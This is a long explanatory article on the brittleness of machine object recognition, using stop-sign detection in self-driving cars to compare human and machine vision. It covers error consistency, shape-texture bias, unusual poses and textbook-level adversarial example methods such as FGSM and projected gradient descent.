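# The brittleness of machine object recognition and what it means for certifying safe systems

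## How does a camera system recognise a stop sign, and how does a person?

Machine object recognition is the task of identifying which objects are in a scene, and where they are, from camera or other sensor data. Phones use it to sort photographs. Driverless cars, weapon detectors at school doors and military target recognisers use it too, and their errors can hurt people. A recogniser is the trained program that turns sensor data into statements about which objects are present. Before roughly 2012, engineers chose by hand what such a program should measure in a picture, such as edges or patches of colour. Deep neural networks instead learn what to measure from example pictures. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in a thousand categories, has since fallen from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical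 Applications* (2025).

The same recognisers can fail after a change that a person would ignore or never notice. Engineers call this weakness brittleness, and it raises the question of whether anyone can certify such a system to act around people. A stop sign is a useful example of how machine and human recognition differ, because road authorities designed it for human eyes. It is red and eight-sided, with one word in capitals.

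### From light to class scores

Daylight reflects off the sign, passes through the camera's lens and falls on a chip covered with tiny light sensors. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller calls cameras passive sensors because they depend on existing light, whereas lidar and radar send out signals and measure what comes back. For each pixel, the camera outputs three brightness values, for red, green and blue, normally between 0 and 255. A common input format is 224 × 224 pixels, so the picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A pixel on the red face of the sign might be (180, 30, 40) and one on the lettering (230, 228, 225). None of these numbers marks the boundary between the sign and the background.

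A neural network processes this list in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are numbers set during training, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule, such as setting negative results to zero, and passes the results on.

Convolution is one way to arrange the weights. A small grid of them, often 3 × 3, slides across the picture, and at every position the network multiplies the nine values underneath by the nine weights and adds the products. In a greyscale picture, a grid with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a sum of 0 over an even patch of sky. Over a vertical boundary with brightness 40 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 40) = 480. This grid therefore responds to vertical edges wherever they occur. Grids in the next layer run over the first layer's output and can respond to corners,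 and grids in much later layers can respond to something like an octagon with white strokes in it. The area of the picture that can influence a single value grows slowly, from 3 pixels across after one such layer to 5 after two and 7 after three.

Attention, used in networks called vision transformers, works over longer distances. These networks cut the picture into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in the format above. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, computes how much each patch should count for every other, and replaces each list with a weighted average drawn from all 196. A single layer can therefore combine information from the patch with the letter S with information from the patch with the P, or from the pole below.

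A classifier is a recogniser that gives one label to a whole image. Its last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results. Suppose the scores are 5 for "stop sign", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". The powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which total 171.2, so the shares are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding brings the sum to 1.01).

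If the same classifier is given a picture of a vending machine, the shares must still add up to 1. It has no "none of these" option, so one of the three known signs has to come first, and it can do so by a wide margin. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of −5, −7 and −9 produce the same 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 as before, although all three are now very low. Engineers can add an "other" class or a rule that rejects low raw scores, but an "other" class needs examples, and no collection covers everything that might stand beside a road. The 0.87 can be treated as the chance that the answer is right only if somebody has checked that answers with this score are right about 87 percent of the time.

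### From a box to the brakes

A car needs a detector, a recogniser that finds several objects and gives each a box, a label and a score, because one label for a whole street scene is of little use. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish one-stage from two-stage detectors. One-stage detectors such as YOLO are valued for speed. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose promising regions and then label them, are known for accuracy. Unlike a plain classifier, a detector can leave an unfamiliar object without any box, which may be a worse mistake than a wrong label if the object is an obstacle in the road.

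The system keeps only boxes whose score passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, a distant sign is dropped when it scores 0.42 and kept a moment later when it scores 0.61. A lower threshold would catch the sign sooner but would also let through more red advertisements. Distant signs also cover few pixels. For a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 25 pixels across at 50 metres. If that frame is shrunk to 224 pixels wide, the sign covers about three, which is why detectors usually take larger images. Small signs of the same general kind look much alike, and *Improved Traffic Sign Detection in Videos* (2020) gives this as a reason why softmax picks the wrong one.

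The remedy in that paper is to use neighbouring frames, so that a confident detection in one frame can fill a gap or correct an error in the next. At a steady 50 kilometres an hour, a car takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108 pictures in that time. Ordinary tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. In cars on the market, Wang and colleagues found systems that store the type and position of a detected sign until the car has passed it. One correct detection in a hundred frames may then be enough, but a false detection is stored in the same way.

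The car must then turn the detection into braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe the standard chain as perception, planning and control. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so an error in perception can affect how the car moves. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres an hour takes about 32 metres, so the car must decide to stop by the time the sign is about 39 pixels wide.

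Designers differ on how much the decision to stop should depend on the camera. In Autoware, an open-source driving program, the stopping routine does not need the camera to detect the sign. According to Autoware's *Stop Line*, the program reads the stop line's position from a map, places a stopping point a set margin before it, sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero, and lets the car go once it has stood still for the required number of seconds. The routine uses only stop lines that the map links to a stop sign, according to Autoware's *category stop line*, so a new sign that is not yet on the map would not trigger it. Tesla's driver-assistance feature works mainly from the car's cameras, supported by GPS and map data, and shows the driver a red line where the car will stop, according to the manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*. Tesla also tells owners never to assume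 that the car can see a sign because they can.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras, which read signs, with a map, which serves as a memory. The map lets the onboard computer use its processing for what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. A separate guard checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law while the main system runs, and overrides unsafe actions.

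In such cars, one stage sends the next more than a message like "stop sign, 0.87". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's perception stage probably describes each object by a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning comes out of training. Some of the numbers might indicate a stop sign or a tree trunk, others the position of a pedestrian's head. During training, error signals from the driving decision travel back through the whole network and shape these lists. Engineers cannot simply read such a list, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that supplements the learned vectors with explicit objects and road features, which allow checks while the car is driving.

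### What training rewards

A training program sets the weights using a large number of pictures that people have labelled. For each picture, it compares the network's shares with the label and calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the share that went to the correct class. With the shares from the earlier example, the penalty is 0.14 if the picture shows a stop sign and 2.14 if it shows a speed limit. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of pictures.

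This objective contains no description of a stop sign. Any pattern that predicts the label reduces the penalty, whether it is the octagon and the lettering or a particular shade of red, a grey pole and a junction in the background. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had used location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training pictures equally well, and nothing in the data indicated that the network should use shape.

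Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, so a network's design rules out some wrong rules but leaves others open. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, grass becomes a good predictor of "cow", and the network mislabels a cow on a beach. People also use such context and respond faster when an object is where they expect it, but their recognition suffers much less when the context is missing. Larger datasets do not reliably fix this, because real cows do mostly stand on grass.

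### How a person sees the sign

A driver coming up to the junction also starts from a pattern of light, on the retina. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) reviews behavioural experiments on what happens next. In this account, people divide a scene into objects, which are things that hold together physically. For example, if you pull at the sign, the whole plate comes with your hand, while the hedge stays where it is.

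Part of this work is separating figure from ground. In Kellman Lab's interview *Challenges for AI visual recognition*, the psychologist Philip Kellman describes specialised routines in human vision for finding where one object ends and another surface passes behind it, and for describing the shape of the outline. The visual system also groups pieces of contour that lie close together, continue each other smoothly or move together, so that they look like parts of one thing. If a branch cuts across the sign, the driver still perceives a single octagon that continues behind the leaves, which psychologists call amodal completion. Priming experiments, where a first picture affects the response to a second, provide evidence for this, because a partly covered shape has the effect of the complete shape and not of its visible fragments. The completion takes time to develop, which suggests that signals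 go back and forth in the brain. When a passing lorry hides the sign completely, the driver still represents it as an object in a particular place.

A sign seen from the side projects a squashed octagon onto the eye, but drivers infer depth and perceive a regular octagon turned away from them. They also use expectations. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of a stop sign mostly covered by vegetation, which drivers easily identify from the visible part and from experience. She calls this top-down reasoning, in contrast to bottom-up reasoning from sensory data. However, knowledge does not always determine what people see. Peters and Kriegeskorte reproduce a picture of a horse pattern partly behind a box, in which people may see one impossibly long horse even though they know what horses look like. A driver who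 remains unsure can slow down and look again.

In 2021 Peters and Kriegeskorte wrote that networks which process each frame in a single pass from input to output "represent things as stuff", meaning as textures without objects. They suspected that this explained some of the networks' brittleness. Later results have made part of that judgement out of date.

Some vision networks also group parts of an image into objects. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Kording (2025) reports that a simple mathematical probe could tell from a vision transformer's internal numbers whether two image patches belonged to the same object, with over 90 percent accuracy. Removing that signal made the network perform worse, so the network was using it. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the signal is mostly local. It fades with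 the distance between patches, weakens on large objects, and tends to merge separate objects of the same class, though it holds up well when something covers part of the object. It was also near chance in one of the families of networks examined. On this evidence, a network should group the parts of a small, distant sign more reliably than those of a lorry that fills the frame.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 people accurately recognised objects from fragmented outlines, even when few contours were left. Models began to approach that accuracy only with training sets of around five billion examples. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) describes the first framework to match human accuracy at inferring 3D shape from flat images, without training on the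 test task. The framework also predicted which items people got wrong and how long they took.

Cummings's claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning no longer holds in that form either. Waymo's cars carry a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe pictures and answer questions about them. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo says such a model is too slow to steer the car from moment to moment and too poor at judging positions in space to work alone, so a faster network handles immediate reactions. The human ability to look again when unsure has the weakest machine counterpart. A standard detector receives new frames constantly but does the same amount of computation on each, however doubtful its last answer was.

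The blanket claim that machines lack human object perception is therefore out of date. But the evidence against it comes mostly from laboratory studies of particular models, and the ordinary training objective does not require any of these abilities. Finding out whether the detector in a given car groups contours as a driver does would require testing that detector.

### Brittleness and human-facing systems

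Cummings defines brittleness as an algorithm's inability to generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. The *brittleness* entry in the textbook glossary Terms from Artificial Intelligence puts more emphasis on sudden failure, describing a system that works well in good circumstances but breaks down dramatically on slightly unexpected inputs. Neither definition mentions people, but assessing safety requires comparing the system with them. A brittle system performs well on familiar inputs but fails abruptly or in unforeseen ways after changes that would not mislead a person. For example, a detector is brittle if it reads a stop sign correctly for a year and then misses it because a fence throws a striped shadow across it. If it misses the sign in fog too thick for any driver, it has reached a limit of its camera.

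Such failures can be deliberate or accidental. In a deliberate failure, somebody alters an object, the lighting or an image file to get a wrong answer. If a person still sees the original object, the altered input is called an adversarial example. Accidental failures often come from a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as snow for a detector trained on sunny streets. The two kinds of failure call for different evidence. Engineers can learn something about accidental failures from a million miles of test driving, because unusual conditions occur on those miles about as often as later passengers will meet them, provided the roads and seasons are similar. They learn far less about deliberate failures, because an attacker searches for an input that fails and can then use it every day.

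The harm a recognition error can do depends on where the system is used. A human-facing system is one whose mistakes can directly injure the people around it or cause them to be wrongly accused. The National Academies give the example of a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object it should move. The term refers to the use rather than the type of network, so a detector that sorts holiday photographs becomes part of a human-facing system once a car's brakes depend on it. In these uses both misses and false alarms can do harm, so neither raising nor lowering the detection threshold is simply the cautious choice. A car that misses a stop sign may hit someone at the junction, and one that brakes hard for a sign that is not there may be hit from behind. If a school's weapon detector misses a gun, the gun gets into the school, while a false alarm puts a pupil under suspicion.

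## Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Suppose a driver and a classifier each name 90 out of 100 road signs correctly. They may fail on the same ten signs, perhaps because those are muddy and far away, or each may fail on a different ten. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, researchers show people and models the same pictures and compare the results picture by picture.

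The usual measure is error consistency, written κ (kappa). It expresses how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach if their errors were independent. Two observers who are each 90 percent accurate would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their expected agreement is 0.82. If their observed agreement is 0.85, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. In a set of 1,000 images, both would then fail on 25, compared with 10 by chance and 100 if they erred on all the same images. A κ of 1 means the errors fall on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they overlap no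 more than chance would predict.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap. A κ of 0.17 is what we would see if the classifier copied about one in six of the driver's results and otherwise succeeded or failed independently.

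κ is harder to interpret when the two observers differ in accuracy. If a person is right on 95 percent of the images and a model on 60 percent, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the model fails on every image the person gets wrong. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 however many the other makes. κ is also noisy. With 400 images, its 95 percent confidence interval can span about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines reported in earlier work. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 percent.

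### Pictures made harder to recognise

Clear photographs produce too few errors to compare, so experimenters blur them, add noise or reduce the contrast. But these distortions have no common scale, so nobody can tell from the settings alone whether a certain blur is worse than a certain loss of contrast.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used human performance to measure how difficult distorted pictures are to recognize. Their data came from an existing collection in which people had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as airplane and knife. They first converted the accuracies to log-odds, because scores close to 100 percent bunch together. For each of 65 distortion conditions, they then calculated how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures, in units of the normal spread between people. A clustering method sorted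 the conditions into four groups: almost normal, mildly difficult, severely difficult and extreme. The researchers left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because people did no better than guessing in it.

Researchers tested 31 classifiers and divided each one's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Their measure of agreement combined error consistency with a stricter measure, which counts how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people. On mildly difficult pictures, convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were. On severely difficult pictures, the transformers were as close as the vision-language models, and the convolutional networks were less close, with an error consistency near zero under heavy blur and noise. The paper's introduction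 reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and the statistical tests in its results section support the order given here.

No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. When one participant misnamed a distorted picture, that mistake predicted another participant's response better than it predicted any model's.

The differences between model families may partly reflect training rather than design, because the convolutional networks were all trained on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models were trained on far larger collections of captioned pictures. One of the nine models classed as transformers, EfficientNet, is actually a convolutional network. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. CLIP mainly scores how well a caption fits a picture and cannot hold a conversation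 about it.

Klein and colleagues had already re-analysed the same collection with confidence intervals, using results from 52 networks. They still found a gap between people and machines, but they mostly could not rank the machines, because no network's interval was clearly separate from that of the next network in the ranking. The differences Xu and colleagues report between whole families of models therefore deserve more trust than any single model's rank.

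### Shape against texture

If models fail on different pictures than people do, they may be relying on different features. The best-known test of this is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and others introduced in 2018. A program repaints a picture of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A person or model then names the object. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a classifier answers "cat" for 300 of 1,000 such pictures, "elephant" for 500 and something else for 200, its shape bias is 300 / 800, or about 0.38.

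Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while typical networks score between 0.2 and 0.4. Their explanation starts with newborns' vision, which is blurred, almost colourless and insensitive to faint contrast, and improves over years. A network, by contrast, normally gets sharp, full-colour pictures from the first day of training.

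Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to design a filter for training pictures. Early in training, the filter blurs each picture and removes its colour and faintest patterns, then gradually lets more through. They trained several versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1.5 million pictures. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. The version set to prioritise shape reached a shape bias of 0.90. An intermediate version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, while a mild version reached 0.70 and gained two points. Across the settings they tried, more shape bias generally meant less accuracy.

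Blur mattered less than earlier researchers had assumed. Blur alone raised shape bias only to 0.41, whereas the contrast filter alone raised it to 0.73. Strong, coarse patterns of light and dark mostly carry an object's overall structure, and faint ones mostly carry texture, so deleting the faint ones leaves the network little except shape to learn from. The order of the pictures also mattered, since shape bias was lower when the same mixture of filtered pictures was shown in random order.

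The training also helped on a different task, in which parts of a natural scene line up to form a larger hidden shape. People recognise such shapes easily, but the shape-first network named only 36 percent of them, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Three commercial or openly released models, all since superseded, did worse than the shape-first network even though the prompt told them to look for the shape: Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21 percent, GPT-4o 15 percent and Llama 4 Scout 12 percent. A small network with the right training could therefore beat much larger ones in 2025, but this result doesn't show how well larger models do now.

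Filtered training also brought some resistance to damaged pictures. Under the strongest noise, blur and simulated bad weather, the intermediate version was about twice as accurate as ordinary ResNet-50. Against one standard attack that deliberately alters pixel values, its accuracy was 39 percent, compared with 11 percent for ResNet-50, though it still misclassified most pictures.

### What the shape-texture test leaves out

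Shape bias is the number of pictures a network classifies by shape, divided by the number it classifies by either shape or texture. A network that names the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent scores 0.8, the same as one that names the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent. A training method can therefore raise the score by making a network worse at recognizing texture, without making it any better at recognizing shape.

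*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used picture puzzles to measure shape recognition on its own. For example, an image generator produced 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are the same, only their arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. A network earns a point only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

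Among 86 networks, some scored close to people on the puzzles and others close to guessing. Training on repainted pictures, a popular way to raise shape bias, had little or no effect on the puzzle score. The researchers could also raise shape bias without any training, by removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test pictures. The puzzle score predicted a network's robustness to noise better than shape bias did (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62). However, the puzzle set is limited to 72 pairs, all painted animals from one generator.

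Networks that did well on the puzzles combined information from distant parts of the picture. The score of one such network collapsed when the researchers let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when they blocked those nearby exchanges and kept the distant ones.

A second problem is that people often cannot tell what texture a cue-conflict picture is supposed to show. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in these pictures. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. (This measure compares the labels people chose, whereas error consistency compares only whether they were right.) People's well-known preference for shape may therefore partly reflect that they could recognise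 only the shape.

The same pictures are hard for networks too. When convolutional networks could choose among all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent. About three quarters of their answers matched neither, which a shape-bias score doesn't count. Kim and colleagues then built a new set of pictures with cleaner cues, on which human agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old pictures to 0.49 on the new ones, which amounts to no preference.

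Another way to find out what a network depends on is to remove one kind of information from the images and measure how much accuracy remains. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 20 people and a range of networks. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80 percent of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the tiles, which breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, left it with 28 percent. In the same test, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 percent and people kept 76 percent. Burgert and colleagues also point out that participants in the original cue-conflict test answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

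Older convolutional networks relied heavily on small pieces of shape and did badly when those were disturbed, but newer training has closed much of the gap with people. This claim is better supported than the slogan that people see shape and machines see texture, which is too simple. There is also no single scale from machine-like to human-like vision. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed one CLIP model through its training. The model's texture bias fell as training went on, which made it more like people, but its agreement with human ratings of image quality also fell, which made it less like them.

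### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

People can usually recognise a bus lying on its side, but in 2019 image classifiers often failed when objects appeared in unusual positions. Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated 3D models of familiar objects into many poses and found that a leading classifier mislabelled 97 percent of the poses, although it recognised the same objects in their usual ones. ObjectNet, a test set from the same year, contains 50,000 photographs of household objects in deliberately varied rotations, rooms and viewpoints. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

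Those figures are now out of date. By 2022, Google's CoCa, a vision-language model, identified about 83 percent of the ObjectNet pictures. Progress came largely from scale. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains that a more targeted remedy is difficult because it would require collecting a very large number of photographs of objects in odd positions.

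People need time to recognize objects in unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), participants were right 98.9 percent of the time with unlimited viewing time, 88.4 percent when they saw the picture for 150 milliseconds and 69.8 percent at 40 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds they were prone to error, as networks are, but their mistakes were still not on the same pictures. The hurried participants relied more on the object's structure, and the networks more on its details. Older experiments had found that people take steadily longer to recognize an object the further it is rotated from upright, whereas a standard network does the same amount of computation at any angle.

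More recent studies test how well models understand objects in three dimensions, rather than whether they can name rotated ones, and the results depend strongly on the model. The human-level system that Bonnen and colleagues tested had learned from multiple views of the same scenes. It scored 83 at picking out the object with a different 3D shape, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. People scored 79, and the single-image network that supplies the system's visual input scored 29. Recent general-purpose networks still lose accuracy at separating objects from their surroundings as the camera moves away from familiar views, according to *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025). In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine openly available vision-language models could usually detect that an object had rotated but were close to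 guessing when asked how far.

### Why equal accuracy is not equal perception

It has become harder to argue that machines make different mistakes from people simply because they make more of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that blur and compression damage are common in pictures on the web, so training on such pictures already prepares models for the older tests. They therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur naturally. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen people classified the distorted pictures in 11,400 laboratory trials, and the researchers ran 58 vision models on the same kinds of pictures.

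The best models matched or beat the best people. They did much better on pictures covered with stickers or geometric shapes, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that reduces the picture to bent vertical lines. Yet error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older and weaker models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models recognize objects differently from people, probably in part by using clues from the background.

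Part of this low consistency may be an artefact, because a model that is much more accurate than a person cannot have a high κ with that person. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes low values in earlier work at least partly to such differences in accuracy. The picture puzzles avoid this problem because they can be used to compare two networks that are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A transformer trained only on labelled pictures scored 76 percent on ImageNet, and a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with captions scored 75 percent. On the puzzles, the first solved 24 percent of the pairs and the second solved 78 percent.

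Ordinary photographs could not have revealed this difference. As with the cows on grass, several cues usually point to the same label, so two observers can agree on thousands of pictures while using different rules. They disagree only on pictures where the cues conflict.

Different mistakes can be an advantage. If a driver and the car they supervise each miss 10 percent of difficult signs, and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same sign 1 percent of the time. With a κ of 0.17 this rises to 2.5 percent, and with a κ of 1 to 10 percent, so a person is a better backup for a machine whose mistakes differ from their own. However, this only works if the driver is watching, and unfamiliar failures make it harder to know when to watch. Drivers expect trouble in fog, but few would expect it from a fence's shadow on a clean sign. Engineers who test only pictures that look difficult to them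 will likewise leave out some of the pictures on which the machine fails.

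## Why can a change people do not notice alter the machine's answer?

A classifier can fail on a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported this, describing networks that did well on new photographs but failed on altered copies that people could not tell from the originals.

To define such a case, write the picture as a list of numbers x, the classifier as a function f that turns x into a label, and the attacker's change as a second list δ of the same length. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if

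f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit". The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Researchers usually measure size in one of two ways. The max norm is the largest change at any pixel value, so with a budget of 4/255, every value can change by up to 4 brightness levels. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change at a few values if the rest stay almost the same.

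The formula does not measure whether people notice the change. Researchers pick a small ε and assume that the object in the picture stays the same. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly and notes that an adversarial change may be visible as long as it does not alter the object's true class.

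### How an attacker finds the change

An attacker can use the same calculation as a training program, but to change the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker works out how the penalty responds to each pixel value, a list of responses called the gradient, and adjusts the pixels to raise the penalty.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

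x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the training penalty for the picture with its correct label, ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Suppose the gradient at a red pixel (180, 30, 40) on a stop sign is (0.002, −0.0001, 0.00003). If each value can change by at most one brightness level, the pixel becomes (181, 29, 41). The third value hardly affects the penalty, but the limit applies to each value separately, so changing it doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

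An attacker can compute such a change with a single gradient calculation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that this method produced error rates of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, with limits of 2 to 32 brightness levels on the change to each pixel. Raising the limit sixteenfold added very little to the error rate, probably because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the picture and a long step overshoots.

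Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. At each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient for the current picture and moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the penalty. The attacker then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit, which is the "projection". With a budget of 4 levels and steps of 1, a pixel value that starts at 180 can change by 1 at each step but must stay between 176 and 184. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the attack as a search for the highest penalty within the budget, and this method became a standard test. In a targeted attack, the steps lower the penalty for the label the attacker wants.

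Both methods require the network's weights. An attacker without them can build the change on another network and hope it transfers, meaning it also fools the target network. Both methods also assume that the attacker can edit the image file. Printing or projecting a change onto a real sign is harder, because the change must still work at different distances and viewing angles and after a camera has captured it.

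### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a very simple classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction that suits its weight, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and weights of average size 0.01, this is

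1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

Each value has moved by only one brightness level, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Before the change, the scores were 5 for "stop sign", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". If the change adds 5.9 to the "speed limit" score alone, that label's share rises from 0.12 to 0.98.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical effect is 1/255 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the effect of the deliberate change. A recogniser can therefore work for years despite camera noise and still fail on a deliberate change that is no larger.

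The gain of 5.9 depends on the weights. Engineers usually start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs. With weights of about 1/√n (0.0026 here), the gain would be 1.5, and it would still grow with the size of the picture, but more slowly.

A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent. This rose to 99 percent when Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel value by a quarter of its range, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. Deep networks consist largely of parts that behave linearly over wide ranges of input, though the whole network is not linear. When the researchers moved a picture steadily along the attack direction, a deep network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled a long continuous stretch. This counts against the 2013 report's suggestion that adversarial pictures might be extremely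 rare but scattered everywhere, like fractions among the numbers.

Averaging over several networks did not help much either. A group of twelve got 91.1 percent of the digits wrong when the attack targeted the whole group. An unusual type of network that responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned got 55.4 percent wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was just 1.2 percent. However, such networks generalise too poorly to replace ordinary ones.

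The linear argument explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why the weights favour patterns that mean nothing to a person. It also does not prove that the weakness is unavoidable. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

### Is high-dimensional space itself the cause?

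*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that even a low error rate may put an error close to almost every picture. If all possible pictures were spread evenly over a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, their positions along any one direction would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√150,528 of the radius, or 0.26 percent. If a classifier were wrong about one in a thousand of them, the errors would be farthest from the other pictures when grouped in one round cap. Even then, the cap would begin 3.09 standard deviations from the middle, so for half of all pictures, the distance to the nearest error would be at most about 0.8 percent of the radius.

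A point chosen at random from a sphere would look like television static, so real photographs are not spread evenly over one. The textbook account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises this difficulty and asks whether photographs have enough structure for the result not to apply to them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises a more general theorem by Ali Shafahi and others, which does not assume that pictures lie on a sphere. If there is a fixed limit on how densely the pictures of a class are packed, the chance that a picture has an adversarial example approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so photographs may be packed too densely for the theorem to tell us much about them.

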